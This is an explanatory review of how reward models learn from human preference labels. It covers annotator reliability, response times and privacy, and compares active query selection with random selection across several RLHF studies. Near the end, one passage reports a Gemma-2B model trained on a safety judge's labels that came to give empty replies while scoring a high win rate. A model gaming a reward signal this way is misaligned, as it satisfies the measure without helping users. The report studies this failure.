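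Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its score distribution gives lower scores to responses on which the labels conflict. With fixed score levels, this reduced how often the reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one from 32% to 13%, without reducing its accuracy on helpfulness. An ordinary reward model trained on the same mixture scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time.

### Choosing whom to ask

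*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a developer who knows each annotator's β can sometimes learn more by asking a less reliable one. If reply A is better than reply B, a perfectly rational annotator picks A every time, whether the gap is small or large. A less rational annotator picks B more often when the gap is small, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals its size.

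Suppose a developer already knows that A is better, but the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3 points. An annotator with β = 10 would pick A more than 99% of the time in either case, so the expected gain is only 0.003 bits. An annotator with β = 1 would pick A 62% of the time for the small gap and 95% for the large one, which gives 0.13 bits. The more rational annotator is more informative when the developer doesn't know which reply is better. In the earlier example, with gaps of +2 and −2, the annotator with β = 10 gives a full bit and the one with β = 1 gives 0.47.

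We can estimate the size of the gap between two replies from an annotator's mistakes only if mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. An annotator who picks at random 30% of the time and otherwise always chooses the better reply, A, will pick A 85% of the time however large the gap is, so their mistakes can't be used to estimate it.

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 annotators, with rationality β from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. At each step, the learner asked the annotator whose answer would reduce its expected error the most. Over 100 questions, this did better than always asking the most rational annotator, always asking the one with β = 1, or choosing one at random. The learner started with highly rational annotators to find out which restaurants were better, then moved to less rational ones as the remaining uncertainty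 became about how much better they were. The simulation gave the learner every annotator's true β, and all the annotators shared one reward function.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the annotator together. They give each annotator a separate β for each topic, so someone can be reliable on law and unreliable on music. With β included, the Fisher information from one answer is

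β² · p(1 − p) · d dᵀ,

where d is the feature difference as before and p is now the probability that this annotator picks the first response. The method selects the pair of question and annotator that raises the D-optimal criterion the most. A higher β raises the first factor but also pushes p towards 0 or 1, which lowers the second. The product is largest when β times the reward gap is about 2.4. For a gap of 2 points the best annotator has β = 1.2, and one with β = 4 gives about a twentieth as much information. The formula uses the current estimate of the gap, so it can choose the wrong annotator if that estimate is badly off.

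Liu and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset that records which annotator gave each rating. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated β for each combination before selecting any labels. To fix the scale, they set β to 1 for every group on one topic. Fixing a single value would usually be enough, so their choice also assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic.

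They then used each reward model to pick the best of two to four replies and looked up the scores that people had given the chosen replies:

| What the method selected | Average score, batches of 50 | Average score, batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and annotators | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotators only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Questions only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Joint selection came first in both columns, but its lead over random selection was at most about one point. Choosing only the questions did worse than random. In the simulations, by contrast, the choice of questions had mattered more than the choice of annotators. A developer with new annotators would also have to collect labels to estimate β before making any of these selections.

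In another simulation, they added random amounts of up to 3 to values of β between 0 and 2, and the method still worked well. Overestimating β in this way was the harmful kind of error in Ghosal and colleagues' experiments. But these overestimates went into the formula that selects questions and annotators, so the test is weak evidence about using a wrong β to interpret the answers. Ghosal and colleagues tested the two uses separately and found that an error in either can matter more, depending on which kinds of feedback the learner misjudges.

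### Learning about annotators from their answers

Asking the same question again is the simplest test of reliability. It works much better if the developer knows that the same person is answering. Suppose 69% of anonymous labels favour reply A. At least three situations would produce this figure:

| Situation | Two different people agree | One person agrees with their earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
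| A is better by 2 points and everyone has β = 0.4 | 57% | 57% |
| A is better by 2 points, half have β = 1 and half answer at random | 57% | 65% |
| 69% of people always prefer A and 31% always prefer B | 57% | 100% |

Asking new people the same question gives the same result in all three cases, but asking the same people again separates stable disagreement, which the developer may want to respect, from noise. To do this, the developer needs a stable pseudonym for each annotator, such as a random code, but not a name.

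When questions are repeated to check an annotator's consistency, the annotator may remember their earlier answers and look more consistent than they are. Repetition also can't reveal a consistent bias, such as always picking the longer reply. A careful annotator will look unreliable if the repeated questions compare replies of nearly equal quality.

Questions with known answers can reveal such a bias, and Metz and colleagues suggest using the estimate to correct later feedback. But a reliable estimate takes many questions. Suppose an annotator gets 16 of 20 right, on pairs where the better reply scores 2 points higher. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 58% to 92%, so β could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.2, and one of their labels on the earlier example could provide anywhere from 0.02 to 0.59 bits. With 160 of 200 right, the range for that label narrows to 0.17 to 0.39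 bits.

Questions with known answers also tend to be easy and factual, and an annotator's accuracy on them may not carry over to hard questions. On matters of taste, the developer decides which answer counts as right. For example, a low-income student who wants to read about the Pell Grant would fail a test question that treated the majority's preference as correct.

A developer can also ask annotators how confident they are. In the earlier example, if the half of the pool who guess admitted it, a label would be worth 0.24 bits on average instead of 0.11. But *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can misjudge their own certainty and that such ratings require extra work. The developer can check the ratings using questions with known answers. If someone is right on only 70% of the questions they say they are 90% sure about, the developer should use 70% for that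 rating.

### What response times add

Each answer comes with a response time, and people tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up as a random walk until it reaches a boundary for one of the options. A larger reward gap between the options pushes the walk more strongly in one direction, so it reaches a boundary sooner.

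*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses this model to get past a limit of binary labels. The paper proves that a reward model which learns about a new person only from their choices cannot adapt correctly to every possible reward, and that adding response times removes the obstacle. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. In the paper's version of the drift-diffusion model,

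average choice / average decision time = 2 × reward gap.

For a gap of 0.5 points, the average choice is 0.245 and the average time is 0.245 of the model's time units, so the ratio of choice to time is 1. For a gap of 3 points, they are 0.905 and 0.151, so the ratio is 6. Time is most useful where choices stop being informative. People choose A more than 99% of the time whether the gap is 5 or 10 points, but they take about half as long to choose when it is 10.

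The formula covers only the time spent deciding. With text, annotators spend most of their time reading, so an easy choice can look hard because a reply is long. Some people are also slow or cautious by habit. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training loss designed to keep small errors in the timing model from biasing the learned reward. The loss does not protect against large errors, such as those caused by an annotator taking a break before answering.

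ResponseRank uses the order of response times rather than modelling the times themselves. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. It never compares one person's speed with another's, so a slow reader causes no problem. Developers can also group comparisons by text complexity. A comparison without a recorded time forms its own group, where the method reduces to ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

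In tests with artificial data, the method needed 61% to 83% as many comparisons as ordinary training, a label efficiency of about 1.2 to 1.6. Shuffling the response times removed the benefit, so the times were its source. But Kaufmann and colleagues generated those times by computer, with random differences in speed between groups. Their language-model experiment used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so it doesn't show how well the method would handle real reading times.

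### Inferring types of annotator

A mixture model treats each annotator's type as unknown. The developer specifies a few types, such as careful and random. The model then estimates the reward function, the share of each type and the probability that each annotator belongs to it.

Suppose careful annotators (β = 1) and guessers are equally common, and the reward model can already identify the better reply in 20 pairs with gaps of 2 points. An annotator who gets 16 right has a 97% probability of being careful, while one who gets 13 right has a 6% probability. These figures look much more precise than the confidence interval for β above only because we assumed just two types. A person with β = 0.4 would get about 14 right, and we would have to classify them as either a careful annotator who made unusually many mistakes or a guesser who got lucky.

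The types can also differ in what they want. In their 2026 survey, Liu, Shi and Sun describe reward models that fit a subgroup or an individual, and ask whether the developer should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or a compromise acceptable to all. Statistics cannot settle that choice. The choice affects how informative a label is, because strong evidence of one group's preferences may be weak evidence of the average.

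If a mixture model allows annotator types to differ only in reliability, it will treat unusual preferences as noise. A minority whose choices contradict the consensus gets a low β, so their later labels count for less. Distinguishing unusual preferences from noise requires several answers from each person. With one anonymous label per person, the three situations in the table of repeated questions look identical, so a mixture model cannot separate them.

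### Privacy

Most of these remedies link one person's answers, and a long series of linked answers can identify that person even without a name. Someone's choices about the Pell Grant may hint at their income, and choices about medical or political questions can reveal more. Response times also record when and how they worked.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping only what the calculation needs:

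- Use a random code that differs from project to project, and store the payment records that connect it to a name elsewhere.
- Delete the code once it has served its purpose. Kaufmann and colleagues use annotator identities only to group comparisons, so the codes can go before training starts.
- Keep an estimate of reliability instead of the answers behind it, or estimate β for groups of annotators, as in the PRISM experiment. A group with only two or three members hides very little.

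Each of these steps rules out some later checks. After deleting the codes, a developer can't find out whether a 69% majority reflected noise or disagreement, so it makes sense to run the repeated-question test first.

### Stored labels with no annotator record

Anonymous labels still support some conclusions. A developer can measure which prompts and responses the labels cover, how evenly people split on each question, and how well the reward model predicts held-out labels from the same source. The developer can also use the r² check to compare subsets for signs of mixed criteria and, with a trusted validation set, use influence functions to find suspect labels. These methods don't show whether a split vote comes from noise or disagreement, how much a response is worth to the people who want it, or whether the annotators resemble the chatbot's users.

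Expected information gain depends on β, so it has no single value for such data. The developer can calculate it for several plausible values of β and report the range. The table shows the results for three queries. For each query, two equally likely reward functions predict the gaps shown.

| Query | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap is +2 or −2 | 0.04 bits | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bits |
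| Gap is +0.5 or −0.5 | 0.003 bits | 0.04 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Gap is +1 or +6 | 0.06 bits | 0.14 bits | 0.01 bits |

The query with gaps of +2 and −2 ranks above the one with +0.5 and −0.5 at every value of β, so the developer can order those two without knowing anything about the annotators. The query with gaps of +1 and +6 ranks first at β = 0.25 and last at β = 4, so a developer who can't rule out either value can't say whether it was a good use of an annotator's time.

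## Whether informativeness scores predict learning

If a score measures informativeness, a reward model should learn more from 1,000 comparisons chosen by that score than from 1,000 chosen at random from the same pool, with everything else kept the same.

Random selection is surprisingly hard to beat because it needs no computation, samples from the whole pool, and doesn't rely on uncertainty estimates, which can be wrong.

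### Early results

Christiano and colleagues tested this in 2017. Their method sent annotators the pairs of clips on which a small ensemble of reward models disagreed most. In experiments with synthetic answers, this rule led to worse performance than random selection on some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and thought the expected value of the information would be a better guide.

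Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) had more success in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for robots that learn from preferences. Its simulated annotators have human-like flaws, such as making occasional mistakes, being short-sighted and skipping queries. Choosing queries by ensemble disagreement or entropy generally beat choosing them at random.

Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that, for language models, using an ensemble to select which pairs people compare did no better than selecting them at random. The ensembles' disagreement was only weakly correlated with their error. Human answers are noisier for some pairs than for others, and the ensembles could barely distinguish this noise from a lack of data.

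Melo and colleagues got the same null result in 2024 when they selected Reddit summaries by BALD alone. Their method, which also favors varied prompts, needed a third to two thirds fewer labels than random selection, depending on the dataset.

### A tenfold saving in labels

In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind reported a much larger saving. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* starts from a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model that had been trained on example answers but not yet on comparisons. The team split 202,000 distinct prompts into 200,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test.

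A reward model built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the annotators. It had learned from real human feedback. For each pair of responses, it calculated a Bradley-Terry probability and then drew an answer at random with that probability, so the answers contained noise. The team compared four procedures:

| Procedure | Which chatbot writes the responses | Which pair gets a label |
|---|---|---|
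| Offline | The starting chatbot, throughout | Two random responses |
| Periodic | A chatbot retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online | The latest chatbot, updated after every 64 labels | A random pair out of sixteen responses |
| Information-directed | The latest chatbot, updated after every 64 labels | The pair out of sixteen with the highest score |

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. The information-directed procedure scores each pair with an ensemble of 100 members and chooses the pair whose predicted choice probability varies most across its members. This is the variance score compared earlier with information gain, so it measures disagreement but can rank some queries differently than information gain does.

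In one of the team's examples, the task is to classify a comment about water-rich foods as positive or negative. The lowest-scoring pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The highest-scoring pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so the annotator's choice between them is informative. The ensemble had not yet trained on any labels, so its disagreement came from its randomly initialized networks and mostly reflected how differently the language model represented the two replies.

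The information-directed procedure needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in label efficiency. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated annotator prefers the trained chatbot's reply to the starting chatbot's.

Only part of that gain comes from choosing informative pairs. Offline training always compares replies from the starting chatbot, so the reward model never trains on the kind of reply a better chatbot writes. The online procedure fixes this, and it did much better than offline training while still choosing pairs at random. Selection accounts for the further gain from the online procedure to the information-directed one. The team plots both curves and calls both gains enormous, but gives the tenfold figure only for the two changes together. If online updating alone had a label efficiency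 of 4, for instance, selection would account for the remaining factor of 2.5.

The comparison between these two procedures is fairly well controlled. Both add a small positive amount to the training signal, which the team calls an affirmative nudge. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed. The information-directed procedure has a larger scoring head, but the team found that a larger head didn't help the other procedures.

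The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. The team fitted this curve to the results of each procedure:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves suggests that the information-directed procedure with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. A million is 5 times the size of the training set, and a billion is 5,000 times.

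The result is also sensitive to b. Setting the two win rates equal shows that label efficiency grows as n to the power (b / b′ − 1), where b′ is the constant for offline training. For label efficiency to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times b′. If b were 1.8 times b′, label efficiency at a million labels would be about 230. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100% and that neither levels off earlier.

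### No consistent gain over random selection

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It also used responses from the latest version of the chatbot, but trained the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The four language models it tested had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples from each.

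Automated judges supplied the labels and measured the win rate against the starting model. Oh and colleagues deliberately chose judges of different quality: DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5.

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of language model, judge and dataset. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three runs. The table shows five of these combinations, including the most extreme. The second figure in each cell is the change in average accuracy on standard benchmarks, in percentage points.

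| Language model, data and judge | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, Beaver | 55%, −9.6 | 76%, +0.1 |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness, DeBERTa | 79%, −12.4 | 97%, −0.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | 85%, +0.5 | 66%, +0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | 55%, +0.1 | 49%, +0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | 81%, +1.1 | 44%, −9.4 |

The first two rows give the strongest evidence for active selection. Some Gemma-2B runs lost much of their general ability with random selection but kept it with active selection. The average and spread in the first row are consistent with one of three runs collapsing. But the last row shows a collapse under active selection, and with Skywork as the judge on UltraFeedback, both methods lost more than 9 points on two of the three language models. Active selection may have made training more stable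 in one setting, but it doesn't reliably prevent these losses.

Selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the model took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The extra computing is hard to justify when a reward model supplies labels at almost no cost, but it would add little to the expense of having doctors label the data.

These results are weak evidence about expected information gain, because the study used a different score. It first picked the prompts with the highest policy entropy, which measures how varied the chatbot's replies are. A chatbot has high entropy when someone asks for a poem, since many poems would do, but that doesn't mean it is unsure which poems people prefer. The method then picked the pairs with the largest reward margin, where the chatbot already favoured one response most strongly. Labelling such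 a pair usually causes only a small update, and Qi and colleagues recommend training on the pairs with the smallest margins instead. The score also doesn't measure disagreement among plausible reward functions. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one selection method.

### Uncertain pairs and pairs with a clear winner

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine rules for choosing pairs of responses, using the same prompts for each rule. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families each wrote a response. An ensemble predicted the reward of each response and estimated the uncertainty of that prediction. The rule then chose two responses, and a language model judged which was better.

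Melikidze and colleagues then used each finished dataset to train two new models, a chatbot and a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the chatbot and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. They treat differences below 0.008 for the chatbot and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

| Rule | Pair it chooses | Chatbot | Reward model |
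|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | The best of four random responses and one of the other three | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the widest range of plausible choice probabilities | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | Two responses that each come first in a random draw from the posterior | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and its strongest rival | +0.016 | +0.230 |
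| DRTS | The best response in one posterior draw and the worst in another | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The pair with the largest gap that is still plausible | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| MaxMin | The judge's best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | A large Qwen model's response and a small one's | +0.137 | +0.100 |

InfoMax, the purest uncertainty score in the table, produced a worse chatbot than random selection. Its reward model was about as good as random selection's, since the difference of 0.019 is just below the threshold. DTS and MaxMinLCB did worse than random selection on both measures. They come from research on finding the best option quickly, so they tend to compare two strong responses.

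The rules that select for a clear difference in quality did much better. DRTS, DeltaUCB and MaxMin beat random selection on both measures, although MaxMin requires judging all 30 responses instead of two. DeltaQwen needs no judge because it treats the larger model's response as better. It produced the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety.

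InfoMax and DeltaUCB score the same pairs differently. If g is the predicted reward gap and w is the combined uncertainty of the two rewards, InfoMax scores a pair by σ(g + w) − σ(g − w), and DeltaUCB scores it by σ(g + w).

| Pair | InfoMax score | DeltaUCB score |
|---|---|---|
| Near tie: g = 0, w = 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| Clear winner: g = 3, w = 1 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

InfoMax selects near ties over pairs with a clear winner, and selecting by expected information gain would do the same. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the success of the opposite approach to lower label noise, since a judge is more likely to label a pair correctly when one response is clearly better.

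Another reason may be that the ensemble chose the pairs, but different models later learned from them. As it collected labels, the ensemble could already predict which response would win in many pairs, so labels for those pairs would teach it little. The new chatbot and reward model had seen none of the ensemble's labels and still had to learn what a good response looks like. A dataset of the pairs that were hardest for the ensemble to predict is poorly suited to models at that stage.

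The savings were largest for the chatbot. It did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB than with 60,000 random ones, a label efficiency of at least 6. The reward model improved more gradually and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. These figures count only labels and leave out the large amount of computing needed to generate 30 responses to every prompt.

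### Tests on smaller reward models

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses a score that favours near ties, and it too beat random selection. For each pair, it calculates a confidence interval for the reward gap and then

score = half the width of the interval − size of the estimated gap.

If the estimated gap is 3 points, give or take 2, the score is −1, because the whole interval favors the same response. If the gap is 0.2, give or take 0.8, the score is 0.6. Selecting pairs by interval width alone would favor the first pair, even though it is already clear which response is better.

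The experiment trained a linear head on a frozen two-billion-parameter language model, using stored human labels from Anthropic's data in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the method was consistently more accurate on held-out comparisons than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal selection did well early but then improved slowly, while choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated gap started slowly and nearly caught up.

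The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models generally scored the new method's picks higher, but the advantage over D-optimal selection was small, and some of the confidence intervals in these comparisons included zero.

Zhou and Biyik tested selection by information gain with five ways of estimating uncertainty. On 12 simulated robot tasks, each method chose 60 queries from a pool of 150,000. They plotted a learning curve of how well the reward model predicted held-out answers. The table shows the average difference in the area under that curve between active and random selection.

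| Uncertainty method | Gain from selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Selecting queries by informativeness clearly helped three of the methods. It had no significant effect on PreferenceEKF, the paper's own method, and dropout did slightly worse with it. The ensemble gained the most but still finished behind PreferenceEKF, which learned well even from random queries.

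When Zhou and Biyik used disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, selection no longer helped the two strongest methods, PreferenceEKF and Markov chain Monte Carlo. The robot policies they trained with the learned rewards performed about equally well whichever method had produced the reward model.

In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) learned a separate reward model for each of several annotators with conflicting preferences. On one simulated running task, they gave each annotator 300 queries, chosen either at random or by entropy from a pool ten times as large. Choosing by entropy gave a small but consistent advantage across five runs. Clip length made a bigger difference. With clips of 50 steps, the robot kept improving after robots trained on shorter clips had levelled off.

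### A case where uniform sampling fails

In some problems, asking about every pair equally often is provably wasteful. Suppose a pool contains 100 pairs of responses with no features in common, so an answer about one pair gives no information about the others. The better response leads by 1 point in 99 of the pairs and by only 0.1 in the last. The developer wants to know which response is better in every pair.

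The error of an estimated gap shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so the number of labels needed to make the error smaller than the gap is proportional to 1/gap². If each of the 99 easy pairs needs one unit of labels, the hard pair needs 100 units.

Labelling all pairs equally requires 100 units per pair, or 10,000 in total, while stopping on each pair once its answer is clear requires only 99 + 100 = 199. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* proves the general version. When one of d pairs has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1, near-uniform labelling needs on the order of d/ε² labels, while the paper's rule needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

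The paper proves this for a rule that selects the pair with the widest confidence interval. In this example, the rule selects every pair for labeling almost equally often, much as random selection does.

Real pools are less extreme because responses share features. A language model can use an answer about one polite reply to predict preferences about another, so answers about the easy pairs help predict the hard one. In this example, getting the last pair wrong also loses only 0.1 points, so a developer who cares about regret might leave it unresolved.

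### Why the results conflict

No single factor explains all these results, but several differences between the studies matter.

How much selection helps depends partly on the variety in the candidate pool, because selection can only help if some queries are much better than others. If a tenth of the queries would each give 0.4 bits and the rest 0.02, a random query gives 0.058 bits on average, and perfect selection gives about seven times as much. If every query gives between 0.15 and 0.25 bits, with an average of 0.2, the best one gives only a quarter more than average. Melikidze and colleagues had responses from 30 very different models, which leaves plenty of room for selection to help. Oh and colleagues suggest that when all the responses come from the current chatbot, nearly any pair is useful. But *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also took its responses from the current chatbot, and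 selection still helped.

Oh and colleagues also argue that modern language models learn so much in pretraining that selection can add little. This is hard to reconcile with the other large studies, which used extensively pretrained models of eight and nine billion parameters. A strong start seems to reduce the benefit of selection in some cases. PreferenceEKF was well ahead of most other methods before it had selected any queries, and selection then added almost nothing.

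The quality of the uncertainty estimate also matters. Zhou and Biyik used dropout and got poor predictions and no gain from selection, and Gleave and Irving had the same problems using ensembles with language models. The method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* uses an ensemble of 100 members, with random priors to keep them diverse. A good estimate is not enough, though. Melikidze and colleagues used a similar kind of ensemble, and InfoMax still did not beat random selection.

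Redundancy affects some designs more than others. In a test with artificial data, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* included 40 near ties that all depended on one shared feature. The rule that picks pairs with the smallest estimated gap used most of its labels on these near ties, and the model learned little about the other pairs. The two largest studies that found gains avoided much of this problem by labelling one pair for every prompt, so a rule could choose between responses but couldn't concentrate on a few similar prompts. The method that Oh and colleagues tested chooses between prompts, which may have made its selections less varied.

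The last difference between the studies is what they measured and on which model. DeltaUCB adds the reward gap to the uncertainty and the rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* subtracts it, yet both beat random selection. The second rule picks comparisons the current reward model is uncertain about, and the researchers tested that same model on ordinary human comparisons, which include many close calls. DeltaUCB builds a dataset for training new models, and its biggest gains were in a chatbot's behaviour. Expected information gain is a prediction about the model that computes it, so it may be a poor guide to which data will train a different model well.

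Win rates can also be misleading. In one run, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on labels from the safety judge, and its replies became shorter and shorter. By step 500, all 16 sampled replies were empty, yet its win rate was above 70%. An empty reply can't be harmful, which may explain the high win rate.

### Who answered the queries

Most of these studies used simulated annotators. The table shows where the answers came from in the main comparisons.

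| Study | Source of the answers | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | People, stored labels | Fewer labels needed, but only with varied prompts |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | People, stored labels | More accurate |
| Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) | People, stored ratings | Slightly worse when choosing questions only |
| Zhou and Biyik, main tests | Simulated from known rewards | Better for three of five methods |
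| Zhou and Biyik, extra test | People, stored crowd labels | No better for any method |
| *Efficient Exploration at Scale* | Reward model | Better, by an unstated amount |
| Oh and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent difference |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Language model | Better for clear-winner rules, not for uncertainty rules |
| Adikari and colleagues | Scripted annotators | Slightly better |

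The results with human labels are mixed. In Zhou and Biyik's work, selection helped three of the five methods with simulated answers but none with crowd-sourced labels. They suspect that the crowd workers' preferences differed from one another.

Simulated answers are usually easier to learn from because they satisfy the assumptions behind the score. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the simulated annotator exactly follows the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. Real annotators may use different criteria, get tired or stop reading halfway through. The team made the simulator's preferences complex by choosing a model much larger than the chatbot, which makes the result more credible. But the same simulator also judged the final test, so the result shows that the chatbot learned from few labels to produce responses the simulator prefers. People might disagree with some of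 the simulator's judgments.

Stored human labels solve only part of this problem. The answers are real, but a method can choose only from pairs that someone has already labelled, and repeating a query always returns the same answer. These experiments also don't test how people would respond to a long series of selected questions. No study in the table had people answer queries as the method chose them. Bıyık and colleagues ran such an experiment with robots, but they compared information gain with volume removal, not with random selection.

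Simulations also assume that every answer takes the same effort. When the models in an ensemble disagree about a pair, people may also find it hard and take longer or make more mistakes. If selected queries take annotators 50% longer than random ones, a method that needs a third fewer labels saves no annotation time.
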